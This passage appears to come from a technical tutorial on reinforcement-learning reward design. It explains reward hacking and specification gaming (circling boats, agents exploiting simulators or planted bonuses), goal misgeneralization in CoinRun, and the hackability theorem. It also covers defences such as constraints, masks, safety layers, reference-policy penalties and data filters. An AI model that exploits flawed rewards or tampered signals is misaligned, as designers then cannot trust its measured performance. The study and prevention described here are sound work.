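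Berseth tested two common algorithms, mostly on difficult video games, and found that the best experience was two to three times as good as the learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the policy's average return stayed near zero even though many of its episodes scored well. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised the returns but widened the gap. HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with continuous actions, showed hardly any gap, but Berseth considers that task easy, so the result is weak evidence about harder robot tasks.

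Some of the gap between a policy's average return and its best episodes is luck. If a policy's returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, its best 5% average about 162 even if it has nothing left to learn. To rule out luck, Berseth also used games without randomness, where replaying the best sequence of actions reproduces its score exactly, and still found gaps. In a simplified version of Breakout, though, the policy came close to its best episodes once Berseth switched off its random exploratory moves.

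For the furniture program, the same check would use the best 5% of rooms from training. If they score about 0.3, the program has never furnished a room properly. If they score close to 1.4, it has furnished many rooms properly without learning from them.

### When nobody can produce the intended behaviour

A person can demonstrate the intended behaviour in minutes when the task is furnishing a room, but few people can steer a humanoid with 35 joints. Without a demonstration, a designer can sometimes calculate the most that the intended behaviour could earn. Suppose a race course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, and finishing is worth 100. A boat that follows the course and hits every target once earns at most 400. If a circling boat earns 500, the reward is at fault because it scores circling above the intended behaviour.

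A designer can also train a second agent to produce the demonstration. Opryshko and colleagues, who planted the flaws in their test tasks, trained an agent on the intended reward with the same algorithm. A designer who can measure success can do the same, using that measure as the reward. If the second agent learns the task, the designer can score its policy under the shaped reward. If success is too rare for the agent to learn, training it on an easier version of the task, with a lighter object or a nearer goal, may still produce a demonstration for that version.

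Knox and colleagues' method of editing the unwanted part out of a recording also works here, provided the edited motion is physically possible.

### A target that the robot cannot meet

Bora's humanoid kept both feet on the ground when it should have stood on one leg. It was rewarded for matching a hand-written sequence of poses and heavily penalised for falling. Every pose was within the joint limits, but the robot could not have balanced in the one with a foot lifted. To hold still on one foot, a robot needs its centre of mass above that foot, and in that pose it was 21 centimetres to the side.

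A robot that copied these poses would fall over. Its best option under this reward was the closest match that avoided a fall, which kept both feet on the ground. Changing the reward terms can change which motion is the closest match, but it can't let the robot copy the poses without falling. That is why all seven of Bora's changes to the reward and the training failed.

Comparing returns would have misled the designer here. Playing back the poses would end in a fall and a large penalty, so keeping both feet down would score higher, and the reward would seem to be at fault. Before comparing returns, the designer should check that the demonstration performs the task.

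Bora corrected the poses by leaning the supporting leg sideways at the hip and turning the ankle the opposite way to keep the sole flat. Each degree of lean moved the centre of mass by about 9.5 millimetres, so moving it the required 21 centimetres would take about 22°. Bora used 20°, which was within the joint's limit of 27° and left the centre of mass 2 centimetres short. When the robot played back the corrected motion without a learned policy, its raised foot stayed off the ground throughout.

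Correcting the target did not solve the learning problem. A policy that had to discover the lean from the reward leaned by only 1 to 3° instead of 20°. The intended motion was now possible, but the policy was stuck. Bora's solution was to feed the corrected motion directly into the joint commands:

$$q^* = q_0 + 0.5\,a + r(t).$$

Here $q^*$ is the commanded joint position, $q_0$ the resting position, $a$ the policy's action and $r(t)$ the corrected motion. The robot performs the motion even if the policy does nothing, so the policy only has to learn small corrections. The experiment covers one simulated robot and one training seed, but calculating where the centre of mass lies requires no training.

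A furniture list can also be impossible to fit. If the seven pieces cover 11 m² and the room has 10 m² of floor, any layout with all seven will have pieces that overlap or go through a wall. Adding up the areas before training would reveal this.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can behave as intended throughout training and then pursue something else in new surroundings. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

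They call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) points out that the problem can occur even with a correct specification, and adds the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

On the training levels, running to the end and going for the coin both earn 10 points. On the new levels, going for the coin still earns 10, but running to the end usually earns nothing. The reward ranks the two behaviours correctly when their returns differ, which never happened in training. The designer therefore has to compare returns in the conditions where the unwanted behaviour appeared, and to change the training conditions rather than the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels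 greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

The furniture program could fail in the same way. If every training room has its door in the south wall, the program may learn to keep the south wall clear, and then block the door with a wardrobe in a room where the door is in the north wall. The task reward would correctly give that layout a low score, since people could no longer reach the furniture. The obvious fix would be to train on rooms with doors in different walls.

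It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects in mazes, using over 100 different training histories, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They found instead that shape generally mattered more than colour.

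The agents' choices were fairly consistent: a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents trained on one goal and then another also kept some of their preference for the first. So if a policy behaves oddly after being retrained on a new reward, the old reward may be the cause.

### Can a designer write a reward that no policy exploits?

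*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studied when a shaped reward can be free of specification failures, as a designer may hope after repairing several. A pair of rewards is *hackable* if the two rank some two policies in opposite order, so whether a pair is hackable depends on which policies are under consideration. If the pair is *unhackable*, switching between those policies can never raise the return on one reward while lowering the return on the other.

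A pair of rewards is unhackable if either one is *trivial*, meaning every policy gets the same return from it, because it then can't contradict the other's ranking. A pair is also unhackable if the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies identically. The main theorem is that no other pairs are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities.

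Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room, but the training reward leaves out the kitchen. If each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, there are eight possible policies, and the two rewards never rank any two of them in opposite order. Leaving out the kitchen is harmless because its true reward is no higher than that of either other room. If the training reward counted only the attic, the two rewards would form a hackable pair. Cleaning only the attic would then get a training return of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms would get 0, although their true returns are 1 and 2.

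Random choices make even the harmless version hackable. Suppose the robot can decide at random each morning whether to clean the whole house or nothing:

| Policy | Training return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms (best on both rewards) | 2 | 3 |
| Clean nothing (worst on both) | 0 | 0 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms with probability 1/6, otherwise nothing | 0.33 | 0.5 |

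A robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen every day to following the random policy raises its training return from 0 to 0.33 and lowers its true return from 1 to 0.5.

The same argument applies to any policy. One mixture of the best and worst policies matches its training return, and one matches its true return. For the policy of cleaning only the kitchen, these mixtures use the best policy with probability 0 and 1/3, respectively. If the two probabilities differ, a mixture halfway between them (here 1/6) ranks above the original policy on one reward and below it on the other. The pair of rewards can therefore be unhackable only if the two probabilities are equal for every policy, in which case the rewards rank all policies identically.

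This argument works only for a policy that makes one random choice and sticks to it for the whole episode. Ordinary policies choose afresh in each state, so Skalse and colleagues needed a more technical proof for them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a simpler explanation. At any policy, each return rises fastest when the action probabilities change in a particular direction. Unless that direction is the same for both returns, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

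Potential-based shaping passes this test because it preserves the ranking of policies, but the overlap penalty fails even if its weight is only slightly wrong.

### What the theorem means for a real agent

The theorem covers every possible policy, while a real agent tries only a few. Skalse and colleagues accept this, writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts some harmless cases. A policy with a low training return and an excellent true return makes a pair of reward functions hackable, but training is unlikely to find that policy. Their example is a robot that is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

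The problem remains even if we consider only good policies. The theorem still holds for just the policies whose training return is within some fixed distance of the best, however small, or just those that are almost deterministic, because each of these sets contains some policy together with all small variations of it.

For any finite set of policies and any reward, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies must differ in more than one way, meaning that if each policy is a point whose coordinates count how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. A designer choosing among 20 saved policies has a finite set, so an imperfect metric may still rank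 them without reversing any pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* considers just two policies, the learned one and a reference, and shows that its repaired reward is unhackable on that pair. The return comparison also checks only two policies, so it can rule out one fault in a reward but not all faults.

The theorem also doesn't account for how much an exploit lowers the true return, so a pair counts as hackable whether the drop is a half or a millionth. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold, and Laidlaw and colleagues' definition avoids the issue by comparing the policy that training favours with a fixed reference.

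*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for simulators. If a simulator and the real world don't rank all policies identically, and neither gives every policy the same return, some change of policy raises the return in simulation and lowers it in reality. The paper also calculates how accurate a simulator must be to rule out large reversals of this kind. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. To guarantee that no change of policy gains more than 10 points in simulation while losing more than 10 in reality, the simulator's probabilities for what happens after any action must be within about 0.1 percentage points of the real ones. Few robot simulators could meet this standard, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

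Both papers assume finite numbers of states and actions, so neither strictly covers furniture coordinates or joint torques, which are real-valued. The result for finite sets of policies doesn't help either, because real-valued actions allow infinitely many policies, even counting only deterministic ones.

The theorem means that even a reward with carefully written shaping terms will almost always need further checking. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the available policies or control how strongly the agent optimises. For rewards learned from data, they recommend training in a safe setting and validating the resulting policy before deployment. Careful design can still help by removing the exploits that training could easily find, such as the one that exempting the tucked-in chair from the overlap penalty removes. Many of the remaining exploits may be too hard to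 find, at least until someone trains a more capable agent.

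## Preventing exploits with constraints, reference policies and data filters

Some policy can exploit almost any shaped reward, so a designer may want protection that doesn't depend on getting every term right. The designer can forbid certain behaviour outright, keep the policy close to behaviour that already works, or, in the newest approach, keep exploits out of the data the agent learns from.

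### Taking a requirement out of the sum

In a weighted sum, enough reward elsewhere can always make up for an overlap or an overloaded motor. *Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps such requirements separate. The agent maximises its return $J_R$ while one or more costs $J_{C_i}$ stay within limits $d_i$ that the designer sets:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i.$$

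Each limit is set in the units of the quantity it constrains, such as newton-metres of torque or the share of a bookcase that overlaps a bed, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many placed items an overlap is worth.

A common way to train such an agent uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight λ that the training adjusts by itself. The agent maximises $J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)$, and after each round the program updates λ with a small step size η:

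$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

The weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

In the bookcase example from the section on weights, 30% of the bookcase overlaps the bed in the best spot the program has found. If the designer limits the average overlap to 3%, λ settles near 3.3, the weight at which placing the bookcase and leaving it out score equally. The program can meet the limit by putting the bookcase on the bed in one room out of ten and leaving it out of the other nine. Training finds the weight without any tuning, but a limit on the average still allows some bad rooms. A limit of zero would rule those out, but the program would then have to leave the bookcase out of every room unless it found a free spot.

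Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* that methods of this kind need a separate estimate of future costs for every constraint, which makes training less stable as constraints are added. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) stays closer to an ordinary reward for walking robots by keeping the constraints as penalty terms in the sum, but it adapts their weights instead of relying on hand-tuning.

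### Masks for illegal placements

A *mask* enforces a rule on every single action by removing the illegal ones before the agent chooses. If the policy gives action $a$ the score $z_a$, and $m_a$ is 1 for a legal action and 0 for an illegal one, the agent picks $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{m_a e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b e^{z_b}}.$$

With a mask, an illegal action has zero probability, even while the agent explores at random. Programs that arrange the components of a computer chip often use masks. They divide the chip into a grid and mask the cells that other components already occupy.

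A furniture program on a grid could do the same. Suppose a 2 × 2 m bed stands in the corner of a 5 × 4 m room, and the next piece is a 1 × 1 m table. The table's centre must be at least 0.5 m from every wall, which leaves 12 m². To avoid overlapping the bed, the centre must also be outside the bed's outline enlarged by 0.5 m, which removes 4 m². The mask allows only the remaining 8 m², so the program doesn't need an overlap penalty to learn which positions are free.

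Real-valued coordinates can't be listed, so a designer can't remove the illegal ones from a list of actions. Yoon and colleagues define the set of legal placements exactly, but their policy samples coordinates from a normal distribution that covers the whole plane, so it can always propose an illegal placement. Their system therefore has to end the episode with a penalty of 10 when this happens. A designer could instead resample the coordinates until they are legal, or settle for a fine grid.

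A mask can also leave the program with no legal actions. If the first six pieces of furniture leave no gap wide enough for the seventh, the mask forbids every position, and the program has to stop or leave the piece out. A layout generator with a mask therefore still needs something to discourage missing furniture, such as the object-count factor in LayoutDSL.

### Moving each action to the nearest safe one

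For continuous actions, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a *safety layer*. The policy may suggest any action, and a final calculation changes it by the smallest amount that keeps a measured quantity $c$, such as a temperature or a position, below its limit $C$. For this the layer must know how the action affects $c$. Dalal and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,000 episodes of random actions to predict the effect one step ahead:

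$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)\cdot a,$$

where $g(s)$ is the sensitivity of $c$ to each part of the action. If the policy suggests the action $\mu$, the layer carries out

$$a^*=\mu-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)\cdot\mu+c(s)-C}{g(s)\cdot g(s)}\right).$$

λ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer computes a new one at every step. For example, suppose a ball at position 0.85 must not pass 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves it 0.1 before the next decision. A velocity of 1 would take it to 0.95. The formula gives λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5 and lowers the velocity to 0.5, which takes the ball to 0.9.

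They compared the safety layer with the usual alternative, a penalty for coming near the boundary. The four simulated tasks were to keep a ball near a moving target, in one or three dimensions, and to steer a spaceship to a target between two walls or inside four. Leaving the safe region ended the episode. They tried six widths for the penalised strip, with ten seeds for each. Many episodes ended in a violation at every width, and the best width differed from task to task with no clear pattern. With the safety layer, no episode in any of the ten seeds ended in a violation. The safety layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, agents without it hit the walls so often that they never learned to reach the target.

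The result is old but still instructive, though Dalal and colleagues tried only one penalty size in each task, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better. The method also assumes that at most one limit is active at a time and that an action shows its effect within a few steps. The layer has to start correcting some distance from the wall, because a spaceship can't stop at once.

These assumptions would not always hold for furniture. When a table is wholly inside the bed, moving it slightly doesn't change the overlap area, so $g$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. If penetration depth is used instead, the correction may push the table into a wall, and then two limits apply at once.

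### Constraints for walking robots

Recent work on legged robots often uses *constraints as terminations*, a technique that needs less computation. When the robot exceeds a limit, the learning algorithm treats the episode as if it had ended with some probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation. It multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. If the robot's expected remaining reward is 100 points, a violation with δ = 0.05 reduces it by 5. The technique works with a standard learning algorithm and handles many limits with little extra computation.

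*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to walk over rough ground. The limits covered torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, the change between successive actions and the tilt of the body. The rest of the reward encouraged matching the commanded velocity and penalized mechanical power. The paper then changed one part at a time. In the table, the share of steps over a limit is for the worst combination of joint and limit, and energy use is measured on flat ground, per unit of weight and distance.

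| Version | Steps over a limit | Energy use | Terrain level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits as constraints | 0.5% | 0.28 | 3.11 |
| Limits as penalties | 1.9% | 0.34 | 3.01 |
| No limits | 53.4% | 1.53 | 2.5 |
| Constraints, no charge for power | 0.86% | 1.18 | 3.72 |
| Constraints, including some on gait | 0.9% | 0.43 | 2.65 |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 13.3% | 0.64 | 3.0 |

Without limits, the policy exploited the simulator with movements far beyond what the real robot could perform. Constraints prevented this best, but penalties came close. The difference lies partly in the tuning, since only one of the three penalty weights that Kordos and colleagues tried produced a stable trot. They trained the penalty version with only three seeds per weight, compared with twelve for the other versions, so I would not read much into the exact ratio between 0.5% and 1.9%.

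The technique can end up favoring violations, because multiplying a reward by 1 − δ lowers it only if it is positive. If a robot earns 1 for tracking its command and loses 3 for using too much power, its reward is −2, and a violation with δ = 0.5 raises that to −1. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues show that this shrinks penalties exactly when a violation occurs. They recommend replacing each penalty with a bounded reward that never falls below zero, for instance $e^{-p}$ in place of $-p$. In simulation, their four-legged robot with an arm, designed for work on the Moon, spent up to ten times less time beyond its soft limits than an unconstrained version, and it never broke a hard limit. Kordos and colleagues subtract a power penalty under the same technique without obvious harm, perhaps because their total reward stays mostly positive.

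Limits can also differ between training and use. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a method that lets an engineer adjust a limit on the finished robot.

### What constraints leave open

A constrained agent still maximises whatever remains in the reward. When Kordos and colleagues removed the penalty for power use, their robot kept within its limits but moved by bounding, which used about four times as much energy. It also climbed harder terrain that way, so bounding was a good way to maximise the reward it had. In the layouts of Yoon and colleagues, the rule against overlaps likewise did not keep furniture from blocking the entrance without the reward terms for usability.

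A wrong constraint does more damage than a wrong weight. Yoon and colleagues forbid any intersection between footprints, so their program can never push a chair under a desk, and a mask would stop it from trying. If overlap instead carried a penalty that was slightly too large, the program might still push the chair under the desk when the gain elsewhere was big enough.

Kordos and colleagues trained one version of the walking robot with added constraints on how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground. Earlier work had used these constraints to make the gait look natural. With them, the robot used about half again as much energy and couldn't handle terrain as difficult as it could without them. The constraints reflected preferences about how a robot should walk that were wrong for rough ground. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constrained learning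 only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints.

### Keeping the policy near trusted behaviour

A designer who can't list what to forbid may still have a *reference policy* whose behaviour is acceptable, such as a scripted controller or a model of ordinary drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues (ICLR 2025) use this kind of policy in both their definition of reward hacking and their remedy for it. Under their definition, a policy hacks the training reward if it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

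Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy. Its *occupancy measure* $\mu_0(s,a)$ is the share of its time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. The training reward $R$ is a *correlated proxy* for the intended reward $R^*$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over that behaviour:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\frac{R-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\cdot\frac{R^*-J_{R^*}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{R^*}}\right]>0.$$

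Here $J$ is the average reward per step and σ the standard deviation, both under the reference policy.

Average speed in the traffic task is such a proxy, because among ordinary drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But ordinary drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so the correlation need not hold there. The remedy is to charge the agent for going where the reference policy rarely goes:

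$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)},\qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right].$$

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this protects the intended reward, provided the new policy visits nothing that the reference policy never visits:

$$\frac{J_{R^*}(\pi)-J_{R^*}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{R^*}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}\right).$$

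If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved on the intended reward, even though nobody has measured that reward. The training reward must rise further to guarantee this when the policy spends much more time in situations the reference policy rarely visits. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some situation. The square root of χ² is about 0.1 for a policy that spends 2% of its time there and about 4.9 for one that spends 50%, if both otherwise divide their time in the same proportions as the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.5, the theorem guarantees improvement only if the training reward rises by more than 0.09 standard deviations in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

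### Why the penalty is on states

Comparing the two policies' action probabilities would be easier, and chatbot developers normally do this. But small differences in action can add up, as they did in the insulin task.

Small differences in action probabilities can add up over many steps. Suppose the reference policy steps left or right with equal probability, and the new policy steps right 51% of the time. The two are almost indistinguishable at any one step, but after 10,000 steps the new policy is on average 200 steps to the right, twice the standard deviation of the reference policy's final position. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general.

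The two kinds of penalty are the same when the whole task is a single decision, as when a language model writes out a complete room and then gets one score. The usual penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model is therefore adequate in that case. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that acts 50 times a second, because its task involves many decisions.

Nobody can compute the occupancy measure of a complex policy exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and derive the penalty from its output. The table compares both kinds of penalty on the three tasks from the section on detection and on a small grid where a robot earns reward for watering tomatoes, but also for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The figures are median true rewards over five seeds, and higher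 is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that the flawed rewards had caused. The penalty on visited states and actions did better in every task. It closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

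These are also best cases, because the table uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the weight that way. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* raises this objection and trains the policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the training reward. The designer must still pick the correlation, and the paper concedes that there is no principled way to do so.

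It also found a weakness in the original implementation. In theory, the penalty for visiting a state that the reference policy never reaches is infinite, but the trained policies sometimes visited such states anyway because the discriminator had received too few updates to detect them. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

### What staying close costs

The penalty doesn't distinguish a clever improvement from an exploit if both are far from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy earns a return of 10, a good policy earns 30 at a distance of 3, and an exploit earns 50 at a distance of 4. No penalty weight λ makes the good policy score highest, because it beats the reference only if 30 − 3λ > 10, which requires λ < 6.7, and beats the exploit only if 30 − 3λ > 50 − 4λ, which requires λ > 20.

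Opryshko and colleagues checked how often this happens in four gridworlds. They compared three ready-made policies (a safe one, an exploiting one and one trained on the intended reward) and asked whether any penalty weight would rank the intended-reward policy first. They used ten seeds and four methods, which combined two measures of distance with two ways of turning the agents' value estimates into policies. In 9 of the 16 combinations of gridworld and method, no seed had a weight that worked. In one gridworld, every seed had one under two of the four methods. The test didn't train any agents with the penalty, and it comes from the designers of a competing method, but the same arithmetic applies to any reference policy that is much worse than what the designer hopes for.

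### Filtering what the agent learns from

The competing method, *Modification-Considering Value Learning*, screens individual *transitions* and uses no reference policy. Transitions are the records an agent learns from, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

It starts from data that contains no exploits. From this the agent learns a reward model $\hat R(s,a)$, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function $\hat Q(s,a)$, which predicts the return that follows. Every new transition then goes through these steps:

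1. Compare the observed reward with the prediction. If they nearly agree, store the transition and go to step 5.
2. Make two copies of the agent. Train one on the stored data and the other on the same data plus the new transition, for the same number of updates.
3. Let both copies act from the same starting states for $n$ steps, and score each with the current estimates, held fixed: $$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\hat R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n\hat Q(s_n,a_n).$$
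4. If the copy that saw the new transition scores lower, discard the transition and reset the environment. Otherwise store it.
5. Train the real agent and its reward model on a batch of stored data.

The score in step 3 uses predicted rewards, not observed ones. In the simulated arm example, holding the hidden button gives a reward of 50. An arm that has only moved at random has almost certainly never held the button long enough to get this reward, so its reward model predicts high rewards only near the target. When the arm does receive the 50 points, the gap between the predicted and observed rewards triggers a check. The copy trained on this transition goes to the button, away from the target, and gets a lower score, so the filter discards the transition.

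The length of the trial training matters. The filter failed when Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single update, because one update barely changes what the agent does. In the gridworlds, they trained each copy for 5,000 updates. Discarding a transition whose reward was rejected worked better than replacing the reward with a large penalty. The penalised examples stayed in the data, so the copies no longer learned the exploit that the check was supposed to reveal.

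If the score is always within ε of the intended return, the filter rejects every transition whose inclusion would lower that return by more than 2ε. The hard part is getting a score that accurate.

### Results with planted bonuses

Opryshko and colleagues tested the filter on three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, with ten seeds each. Besides the arm, there was a four-legged "ant" that got a large bonus for combining high speed with hard contact forces, and a "cheetah" that got one for running fast with its front close to the ground. The bonuses imitate tampering or faulty sensors and did not count toward measured performance. The standard algorithm exploited them. With the filter, agents performed comparably to those trained on the intended reward, but training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

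A simpler method did about as well on these robots. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the random starting phase and trained the agent on its predictions alone, accepting every transition. The agent did as well as one trained on the intended reward in all three robot tasks and two of the four gridworlds. The best evidence for the filter therefore comes from one gridworld where the frozen model was wrong and performance collapsed without filtering. In one run with the ant, the agent also exploited errors in the frozen model.

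The researchers planted all of these exploits as bonuses that random movement rarely triggered. Ordinary shaping terms, by contrast, give reward from the start. A boat that steers at random will hit some green blocks, so its reward model will learn that blocks are worth points, and the filter will then let circling through. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining the filter with better reward design. Where random exploration finds the exploit quickly, as in their gridworlds, the designer also has to build a version of the environment without the exploit to collect the starting data.

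### An overlap rule, a progress term and a matter of style

Overlap between two pieces of furniture is easy to measure, and the designer usually knows which overlaps to allow, so a constraint works well. It can be a mask on a grid, or a limit or correction applied to each placement when coordinates are continuous. The rule has to include exceptions, such as the chair under the desk, from the start. A reference policy is a weaker choice because it penalizes unusual layouts without ruling out any particular overlap. But it can help with a fault that the constraint doesn't fix, such as a room with only a bed, because such rooms are rare among real ones.

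Similarly, if a robot must keep hold of a person, limiting the distance between its hands and the person during the transfer would rule out even the well-aimed throw that can still earn a reward under the proximity gate.

For a progress term that the agent can collect repeatedly, the best fix is still to rewrite it as potential-based shaping. A constraint against returning to earlier positions would also forbid useful detours. A reference policy that rides straight to the goal would penalize circling, but it would also penalize better routes. The data filter would probably have no effect, for the same reason that it would let the boat circle. It is better suited to rare and sudden rewards, such as those from a failing sensor.

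Style is the hardest of the three to express as a formula, and the gait constraints on the walking robot suggest that forcing it can backfire. If recordings of good behaviour exist, a reference policy trained on them can capture unwritten preferences. It can also preserve variety, as the penalty for drifting from the reference did in AeSlides. Without recordings, a simple physical penalty may be enough. Kordos and colleagues got a natural trot just by penalising power use.
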